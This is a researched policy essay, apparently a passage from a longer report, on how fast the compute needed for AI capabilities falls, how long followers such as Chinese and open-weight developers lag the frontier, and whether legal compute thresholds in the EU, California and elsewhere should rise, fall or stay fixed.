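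Even this may be too high. Newer developers may tune their models to the benchmarks, and the index includes tasks such as using software tools, which almost nobody trained models to do in 2023. Scher also scored reasoning models at their highest effort, so some of the compute saved in training is instead used to run the model. But the critic's own forecast for the following year, about 13-fold on the same index, was not far from Scher's forecast of 20-fold, which had an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

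Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, when post-training is included. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Reports for policymakers also disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites 3 to 60. Over three years, a sixfold annual fall reduces the compute needed by a factor of 216, and a sixtyfold annual fall reduces it by a factor of 216,000.

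### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates assume that better methods reduce the compute needed by the same proportion in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without particular improvements. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. All the tested improvements together made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Even with generous allowances for untested methods, the total gain at small scale was under 100-fold, whereas the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023.

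Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes whose benefits grow with compute. One is the move from LSTMs, an older type of neural network for language, to transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. In the experiments, transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at an easy level of text prediction and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. The other is a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of their extra compute on larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected this in 2022 when it found that training data should grow as fast as model size.

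The results imply a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012 when extended to about 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. Transformers account for a 352-fold gain and the Chinchilla correction for a 3.7-fold gain, which together make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only 20-fold, less than the gain from cheaper hardware over a decade.

Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result for 2023 depends on extrapolating a trend across another five powers of ten. A small error in the trend's slope would change that result considerably. The study also did not run experiments on training data or cover reinforcement learning. But the main finding is plausible, because an earlier study of speech models also found that transformers gained more from scale than LSTMs did.

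Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have gained more from better algorithms than developers with small budgets, but the budget needed to benefit is modest. At Olmo 3 prices, 10¹⁶ FLOP costs about one cent, and the 2023 level of about 10²² FLOP costs less than $20,000. A start-up with $1 million can buy about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to benefit from nearly everything the study measured. Even quite small companies can therefore use past improvements, although a student with one old GPU cannot.

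Future improvements in algorithms could be less useful to developers with little compute. If the next important method helps only above 10²⁵ FLOP, a start-up without that much compute would gain nothing from reading about it. The start-up would also struggle to discover such a method, because it might look useless in small experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them. In that case, progress in algorithms stops adding to capability soon after compute stops growing.

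Expensive capabilities can still become easier to imitate when efficiency gains depend on scale. A new method that helps large training runs most also makes the largest proportional cut in the compute needed for capabilities that used to require such runs. The compute needed for a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore fall faster than for one that took 10²² FLOP. Whether a small developer can then afford the capability depends on how much compute it still requires.

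### Better data and private methods

Better data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. The two designs don't differ enough to explain the millionfold gain in efficiency that a tenfold improvement each year would imply. Developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of BERT's capability and took about 3% of the compute.

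When a small model is trained on a larger model's outputs, estimates of training compute usually include only the small model. They also leave out the price of the data. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and related costs. Some of the apparent saving on computing is therefore spent on data instead. A developer who follows later can avoid much of that cost by downloading good datasets or copying a stronger model's answers.

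Developers also slow the fall in cost for everyone else by keeping some methods to themselves. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates improvements shared across the industry from those specific to one developer. Shared improvements made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period it covers, but a company with poor methods could need up to 61 times as much compute as a rival to reach the same capability in the same year. Scharre's calculation is therefore closer to the cost for a competent follower than for an average newcomer.

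### Checks against real models

GPT-4 gives the most direct test of Scharre's projection. At a rate of 8.6-fold a year, the compute needed to score about as well as GPT-4 on Scher's index fell roughly 150-fold between March 2023 and July 2025, to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. That much compute would cost about $200,000 at Olmo 3 prices, compared with about $950,000 for 2025 at Scharre's rates. On these benchmarks, the cost fell faster than he projected, although a small model that matches GPT-4's score may not match it in everyday use.

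Estimates from comparing pairs of models vary widely. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Epoch AI used the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's earlier models to convert this improvement into a reduction in compute. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score fell two- to fivefold each year.

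Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it on most tests with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that the compute needed falls roughly 40-fold a year. Part of the newer model's advantage came from reasoning at length before answering, which makes it more expensive to run despite its smaller size. But the two models performed similarly before the final stages of training, when neither had learned to reason in this way. Most of the saving in compute therefore seems to come from pre-training, including any use of data written by larger models.

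### The $5.6 million model

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known example of falling costs. Its final training run cost about $5.6 million and used a seventh of GPT-4's compute, a little over two years after OpenAI finished training GPT-4. Scharre's rate of algorithmic improvement implies a sevenfold saving in compute over two years, and he projected that matching GPT-4 in 2024 would cost $4 million. DeepSeek-V3 is also more capable than GPT-4, so methods had improved somewhat faster than he assumed.

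Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B suggests a much faster fall. DeepSeek used an eleventh of the GPU-hours five months after Meta released Llama, which implies a fall of more than 300-fold a year. Most of the difference in GPU-hours reflects how much computing Meta was willing to use on a large model of conventional design. Commentators who took DeepSeek-V3 as proof of a sudden collapse in costs were in effect making this comparison.

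The $5.6 million leaves out experiments, other development and staff. Going by Cottier and colleagues' ratios for other companies' models, experiments and other development would raise the computing cost to roughly $7 million to $22 million, and staff would bring the total to roughly $9 million to $44 million. DeepSeek may have spent less on staff than the American companies behind most of those ratios, or run more experiments.

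A company repeating the work would not have to pay for all of this, because DeepSeek published its methods and the trained model. But it would still need about 1,900 GPUs to finish the run's 2.788 million GPU-hours in two months, and it would have to buy them if it could not rent that many.

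## How long do leading developers stay ahead as costs fall?

Falling costs open existing capabilities to more developers, but they also let leading developers reach more advanced ones. Pilz and colleagues use an example of three kinds of developer to show how these access and performance effects combine.

Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies adding AI to their products, have moderate budgets and do not try to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborations. All three want "Capability X", which a model gains once its performance passes a certain level. At first, none of them can afford it. As chips and methods improve, the large investor reaches it first, while the other two get better models that still fall short. With further improvement the secondary actor reaches Capability X, and eventually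 the compute-limited actor does too. By then the large investor has models well beyond it, on the same budget as before.

Most dangerous capabilities should spread in the same order, but specialised models are an exception. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3 in the same year. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

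The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that every developer gets each improvement at once, and that developers use only models they trained themselves. In practice, budgets change and improvements spread unevenly. This mostly helps the leaders, who have raised their spending fastest, keep some methods secret and in some cases design their own chips. But followers also benefit when they download, rent or steal a model they could not afford to train.

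A developer's lead shrinks when extra performance stops being useful. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a larger budget now gains almost nothing and small developers have caught up. Some tasks also need only limited performance. A voice-controlled device that needs to recognise only a few commands gains nothing from better recognition of rare words. The lead also shrinks when returns to compute diminish rapidly. But where one side wins at another's expense, as in financial trading, even a slight advantage can be worth a lot.

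### A formula for the lag

The example gives an order of events but no dates. For a rough date, suppose that the first model with some capability takes *C* FLOP to train, that the compute required falls by a factor of *g* each year, and that a follower can afford only *C*/*R*. Here *R* is the follower's compute shortfall. After *t* years the capability takes *C*/*g*ᵗ, so the follower reaches it when

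*C*/*g*ᵗ = *C*/*R*, which gives *t* = ln *R* / ln *g*

The table uses values of *g* that span the estimates of progress in training methods.

| Annual fall in compute needed (*g*) | Lag with a tenth of the compute (*R* = 10) | Lag with a hundredth (*R* = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

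The lag grows with the logarithm of the shortfall, so a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute waits only twice as long as one with a tenth. Each doubling of the shortfall adds about four and a half months to the lag at a sixfold annual gain, and about two months at a sixtyfold gain. A policy that makes computing scarcer for a rival therefore delays the rival less when methods improve quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, which corresponds to an annual gain (*g*) between about 3 and 10.

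The formula assumes that the follower learns new methods as soon as the leader does, has a fixed budget, and does not train on the leader's outputs. The two fastest rates do not fully meet the last assumption, because MIRI's data included distilled models, which are trained on other models' outputs.

Followers' budgets usually grow too. If the follower's compute multiplies by *h* each year, the lag in years becomes ln *R* / (ln *g* + ln *h*), where *R* is the shortfall on the day the leader succeeds and *g* is the yearly gain from better methods. With a tenfold shortfall and a sixfold yearly gain from methods, a follower that triples its compute every year catches up in under ten months, compared with 15 months on a fixed budget.

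### Measured lags

Published lags usually measure the time since the leader first reached the follower's current performance. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current performance. The two are equal only while conditions stay the same, so if a follower has just lost access to chips, its past lag is a poor guide to its next one. Lags also fluctuate because developers release models every few weeks or months.

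Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and late May 2026. Its earlier study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found three months. For each day, the researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark results. If its estimated score has to be higher than the older leader's, the average lag is six months.

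That is close to the average lag for Chinese models, many of which are open-weight. Epoch AI estimates that they trail American models by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

Both figures may be too low, because developers can tune models to public benchmarks and American companies do not release all their best models. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen. Applying that factor to Epoch AI's estimate of four months would give nearly eight. The private results may exaggerate the gap a little, because testers often run open models through outside companies that do not always run them well.

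The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the lag on cyberattacks alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models and puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

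AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for cyberattacks. V4-Pro therefore probably lags the leading models by more than seven months on long attacks.

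Later results do not suggest the gap kept closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks, was six to seven months behind. According to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a joint US–UK government assessment put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind on cyber tasks.

### Why followers are closer than their budgets suggest

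Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If what a developer can achieve on a fixed budget improves sixfold each year, a developer that spends a tenth as much as the leader should lag by 15 months. The average lag for Chinese models is half that.

A country's total compute is a poor guide to the size of any one training run. *Why America Wins*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, points out that in both America and China many companies share the total and use chips for many different purposes. The group expects China to be only three to six months behind even if America has five times the compute.

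But single training runs show a similar mismatch. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as much. At a sixfold annual gain, Moonshot should have needed 16 months to make up for that difference in compute. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the ECI to GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, but it would have to be five times too high for the formula to fit.

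Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways for a developer with little compute to keep up. One is to invent better methods than its rivals. Ho doubts that this gives followers an advantage, because testing ideas takes compute and the richest labs can pay for the best researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers around twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs.

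Copying an advance is easier than making it first. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several developers had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Followers avoid much of the risk because they know the advance is possible, but they still have to work out the details and then train a model, which might take another three months. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they still have to do research despite being able to copy. Leaders can also copy from followers, especially those that publish their models.

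Ho finds distillation the most convincing explanation. He guesses that it lets a follower use several times less compute, and notes that it takes surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its use of Claude. If distillation cuts a tenfold compute shortfall to about 3.3-fold, the lag predicted by the formula at a sixfold annual gain falls from 15 months to eight, close to what Epoch AI measured for Chinese models.

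A small model trained on a larger model's outputs cannot learn everything the larger one can do. R1 scored 80% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while models trained on its outputs scored 73% with 32 billion parameters and only 29% with 1.5 billion. Ho also expects trailing developers to need their own large-scale reinforcement learning for many reasoning tasks.

Some writers think that people exaggerate the role of distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that outputs from leading models are a good starting point for teaching a model to reason, but argues that they are far from the main reason for Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says distillation can help labs catch up much faster, but calls the impact of the cases Anthropic disclosed very mixed. These objections count against the idea that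 Chinese labs would stall without American models. But distillation could still reduce the compute they need severalfold, which would be enough for the formula to account for most of the difference.

### What if the United States slowed down?

How much followers rely on leaders' work also affects what would happen if the leaders slowed down. Dario Amodei argued in September 2026 that democracies could slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. His argument assumes that China's speed does not depend on America's. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, questions that assumption. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work.

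The first figure comes largely from Epoch AI's seven-month average. The second is based on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. IFP calculates from past trends that this should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets the Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months. Adding the 6.5 months to the observed lag gives 13 to 14 months.

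IFP's estimate of 13 months is plausible. In the formula with a growing budget, it requires *g* × *h* to be about 13, for example if each year a follower triples its compute and methods improve a little over fourfold. The estimate for distillation is weaker because it relies on scarce evidence, such as experiments with R1. Other estimates are reportedly similar but vary a good deal.

The author prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind another. Besides distillation, drafting includes copying methods that American labs have already shown to work, stealing secrets, and buying training data and practice environments months later at a fraction of the price. The author suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months. But IFP's figures don't account for anything beyond distillation, because a 13-month compute advantage minus 6.5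 months for distillation already equals the observed lag. So either the compute advantage is worth more than 13 months or distillation is worth less than 6.5.

The author also thinks the true American lead is about two months longer than Epoch AI's average, because American labs wait longer than Chinese labs to release their best models. The headline figures don't include these two months. Adding them would put the lag without drafting at about 15 months.

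The analysis considers two ways for the United States to slow down. In one, American companies face limits on their inputs or methods, such as less compute or restrictions on using AI to automate AI research. The author expects this to eliminate much of the lead, but probably not all of it. IFP estimates that a 16-fold compute advantage, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, so halving American compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months. Cutting it by three-quarters would remove six and a half months, nearly all of the present lead, unless Chinese labs also slowed down because they had less to copy. If the limit stayed fixed while Chinese compute kept growing, the loss would grow every year.

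In the other scenario, American labs keep building at the same speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. If drafting is worth about six months to China, and American labs delay their releases by another six, Chinese labs lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. The author concludes that the true gap would probably hold and might widen, although Chinese models would at first look almost level with the American models on sale. Delaying releases also would not stop drafting that happens through researchers changing jobs or talking, or through espionage.

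The author takes these results as a reason to think the United States could regulate without first reaching an agreement with China, though nobody knows what form a slowdown would take. American labs would lose some revenue, but not necessarily to Chinese labs. The argument is strongest for release delays, provided that Chinese labs depend on new American models as much as IFP estimates. If Beren is right, Chinese labs would slow down less.

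It may also be hard to agree on how large a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington this question and getting no clear answer. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks has put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts.

Two changes may soon test these estimates. American labs have made distillation harder, and the November rule on remote access limits the computing power that Chinese companies can rent. An analyst quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) expects the barriers to distillation to slow updates to existing models and the rental limits to affect the next generation. Zhipu's next flagship model had already missed its expected November release. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are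 under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag could reach nine months but gives little explanation for the number.

### What a few months are worth

Models that anyone can download can become much more capable even while their lag behind the frontier stays about the same. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 on the ECI in December 2024. Kimi K2.6, another open-weight model, scored 152 in April 2026, higher than GPT-5, which had come out only eight months before. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag grew slightly between its two studies, from three months to four. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

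For someone planning an attack, what a trailing model can do matters more than how far it is behind the leader. If a model can find a way into a hospital's network, a better model protects the hospital only if someone uses it for defence. Attacks with open-weight models are also cheap. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated networks cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the Claude Opus models. V4-Pro did not get as far, however.

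AISI describes the lag between leading models and open-weight ones as time for defenders to prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber skills AISI had measured. A lag of four to seven months would have put similar skills in open-weight models between August and November, though AISI cautioned that it was not predicting whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

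Defenders can fix many known weaknesses in a few months if they get access to the best models and act on what they find. Browser makers, for example, could shorten the time between publishing a security fix and delivering it to users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but not yet in users' browsers.

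Pilz and colleagues add that leading developers have better models and can also run more copies of them, which helps defenders even when performance has reached a ceiling. Defense may be harder in biology, because a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one, and new treatments take time to test and produce.

Pilz and colleagues' policy advice is mostly about how to use the time before dangerous capabilities spread beyond the leading developers. They want governments to require the largest developers to test for these capabilities and share the results early, so that others can prepare. Cloud providers could check who their large customers are, and developers could give vetted researchers access to a model's weights without publishing them. Where defence looks hopeless, governments could control physical inputs, such as by screening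 orders for synthetic DNA, and prepare to restrict the most dangerous research. Pilz and colleagues also consider a coordinated pause among developers. They think it would probably work only while few developers have the capability. A long pause would need global coordination and strict oversight of compute, because falling costs would let more developers reach the capability.

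## Should a legal compute threshold rise, fall or stay fixed?

As chips get cheaper and methods improve, a fixed compute threshold covers different companies and capabilities each year. Some laws let officials adjust the threshold, while others leave any change to the legislature.

### The thresholds in law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The order also required the Commerce Department to update both thresholds regularly, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

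The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the attached duties have applied since August 2025. A model above the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but its developer can present evidence that it does not. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing this risk. The Commission can change the threshold to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware, and Kumar and Manning (2025) note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that the threshold can go up or down.

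California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report safety incidents and publish a transparency report. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definitions. The California State Assembly lists the removal of that power among several concessions to the bill's opponents. Now only the legislature can change the threshold, although the Department of Technology recommends updates to the law each year, according to the California Governor's Office (2025).

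California's legislators knew the threshold might become outdated. The bill's text, in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. A state report of 16 November 2026, described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, proposes letting officials halt a dangerous model immediately. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that developers would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development.

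New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶ FLOP and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 is similar. It was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with a federal draft. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists related bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

Congress has not passed a compute threshold, but two bills would set one at 10²⁶. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit models above the threshold to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the other bill, the FRONTIER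 Act, in July 2026 (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would let a new Commerce Department official raise the thresholds by rule, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026).

| Law or proposal | Compute threshold | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order (revoked) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission, up or down |
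| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | State legislature |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10²⁶ FLOP | Congress, on the energy secretary's proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Commerce Department, upwards only |

The FRONTIER Act lets the official raise the threshold but not lower it, on the assumption that the main error to correct will be covering too many developers. If a dangerous capability became possible at 10²⁵ FLOP, the official could not lower the threshold to that level.

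### Tests in dollars

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million. A developer that fine-tuned a covered model was also covered if it used enough computing and spent more than $10 million. The text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* bases the fine-tuning cost on the average market price of cloud computing when fine-tuning starts, so a company with its own chips could not avoid coverage by reporting a low internal cost. A state agency could have reset the compute thresholds, but the dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation.

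Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed dollar threshold corresponds to more FLOP. At Olmo 3 prices, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and if chips improve 1.4-fold a year, it will buy about 4 × 10²⁶ in five years. Under SB 1047, the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold would at first have been harder to meet than the $100 million one, because a run of that size costs $140 million. After about a year at that rate of improvement, the run would cost $100 million, and the dollar threshold would then decide which models the law covered.

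A dollar threshold exempts companies that can afford 10²⁶ FLOP only because chips have become cheaper. But the models just below a dollar threshold improve faster than those just below a compute threshold, because they benefit from better chips as well as better methods. At Scharre's rates, the effective compute that $100 million buys grows 3.7-fold a year, while the effective compute from a fixed number of FLOP grows 2.7-fold.

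Changes in market prices also make a dollar test less predictable. Suppose a law used dollars alone, and a developer planned a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for $84 million. A 30% increase in rental prices, like the one in early 2026, would raise the cost to $109 million, which is above the threshold, although the model would be the same.

Dollar thresholds work especially badly for distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their computing cost more than $5 million. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens, the amount Ho thought was enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, takes roughly 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Not counting the smaller model's original training, that costs about $1,100 at Olmo 3 prices, which is several thousand times below the $5 million threshold.

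### What the threshold is meant to catch

Scharre shows that whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover only frontier models has to rise as leading developers use more compute. One meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability has to fall as better methods reduce the compute needed to reach that capability. A fixed threshold gradually covers more companies, because cheaper chips let more of them afford that much compute.

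He estimated that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $155 million in 2024 and $30 million in 2029. By 2028, reaching the same capability would cost less than $1 million and take far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the developer would not have to report the model.

Chip costs may be falling more slowly than he expected. At his rate, a 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost about $80 million in 2026, but the Olmo 3 example gives $140 million. Some of the difference comes from the example's older chips, 16-bit arithmetic and rental prices that include the owner's profit.

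The table starts from 10²⁶ FLOP and $140 million in 2026 and assumes that chips improve 1.4-fold a year.

| Policy | Threshold in 2029 | Cost of a run at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a frontier that grows threefold a year | 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | $1.4 billion |
| Keep the cost at $140 million | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $140 million |
| Keep the FLOP fixed | 10²⁶ FLOP | $51 million |
| Follow a fixed capability, if compute needed falls 2.7-fold a year | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $2.6 million |
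| Follow a fixed capability, if compute needed falls sixfold a year | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | $240,000 |

After three years, the highest and lowest thresholds differ by a factor of more than 5,000, so no single threshold can serve both purposes for long.

A rising threshold keeps the number of regulated developers small, so a regulator can examine each one closely. The simplest version covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. But the regulator has to know that run's size, and public claims about leading models in 2026 differ by a factor of ten or more. A company would also need to know before training whether the law applied, but a rival's secret run might have just moved the threshold. An agency could solve both problems by collecting the figures in confidence and publishing one number each year.

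A rising threshold is harder to set when the largest model is no longer the most capable. GPT-5, for example, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. If one developer trains a huge model with mediocre methods, a threshold at a tenth of that model's compute could exempt better models trained by more efficient rivals.

A falling threshold tracks the danger more closely, but soon covers developers that nobody meant to regulate. At 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a training run costs less than many university grants. Computing is convenient to regulate when few customers and data centres are involved, and officials could no longer count on that. They would also have to choose how fast the threshold should fall, and estimates of the annual drop in compute needed to reach a given capability range from twofold to sixtyfold.

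Instead of choosing a rate, an agency could test models each year, find the least compute used by any model with the capability it is worried about, and set the threshold somewhat below that amount. The threshold might then fall in sudden steps, for example after a developer finds a way to train for cyberattacks with much less compute. It might also rise if defenders fix the weaknesses that a model can exploit, because the model's capability would be less dangerous and the agency could stop regulating similar models.

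A fixed threshold is the easiest for companies to plan around, but each year it covers more companies, including some far behind the leaders, while the models just below it become more capable. If training methods become six times as efficient each year, a model trained with slightly less than 10²⁶ FLOP in 2029 would be as capable as one that needed about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2026, twenty times the highest public estimate of training compute for any leading model that year.

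Scharre concludes that regulation based on compute is useful but can only slow the spread of capabilities. He recommends combining it with rules on the models themselves, such as export controls on some trained models.

### How many models will cross the thresholds?

Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models would exceed the EU and US thresholds by the end of 2028. They first estimated how fast the total computing power available for AI would grow. Training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, and a separate analysis of chip supply and data centre construction projected growth of 3.4-fold a year. They gave the second figure three times as much weight, for an average of about 4.1-fold.

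Next, they assumed that 40% of this computing would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments and to running models.

Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, measured by the compute used to train each one. In most years, each tenfold band of model size had received roughly eight to thirteen times as much total compute as the band below it. In 2023, for example, 90% went to models within a factor of ten of Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest that year at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and nearly 9% went to models in the next band down. Dividing a band's total compute by the size of its models gives a rough count of the models in it. Kumar and Manning repeated the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, including the largest model's share of all training compute.

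| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The number of models that cross each fixed threshold also grows each year. By contrast, a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year (interval 6 to 35), which a regulator with a fixed staff could keep up with.

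The number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP would have to grow 1.6-fold a year from April 2025 to match the median forecast, and the number above 10²⁶ FLOP would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. No one has published a full count since then, but the forecast for 10²⁶ looks too high. If McCandlish's statement and Epoch AI's estimates are right, GPT-5 and most of the Claude models released in 2026 are below 10²⁶ FLOP, and Kimi K2.5 is also below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

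The forecast may overestimate how much computing goes into released models. Anthropic reportedly spent about $9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. To spend 40% of that on training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, at $140 million each, the company would have had to do about 26 runs. Developers seem to use much more of their computing for experiments and serving customers than Kumar and Manning assumed.

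Regulators could have to deal with more or fewer models than the number above the threshold. EU law does not cover models available only in China, for example, and may not cover some image generators. But a company that substantially modifies another developer's model may have duties of its own, and the forecast does not count these modified versions.

### Is compute a good enough measure of danger?

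Sara Hooker, who led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that existing compute thresholds were likely to fail. She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments had not justified setting thresholds at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Better data, fine-tuning and other techniques can make a small model outperform a much larger one, and developers can also improve a trained model's results by running it for longer on each task.

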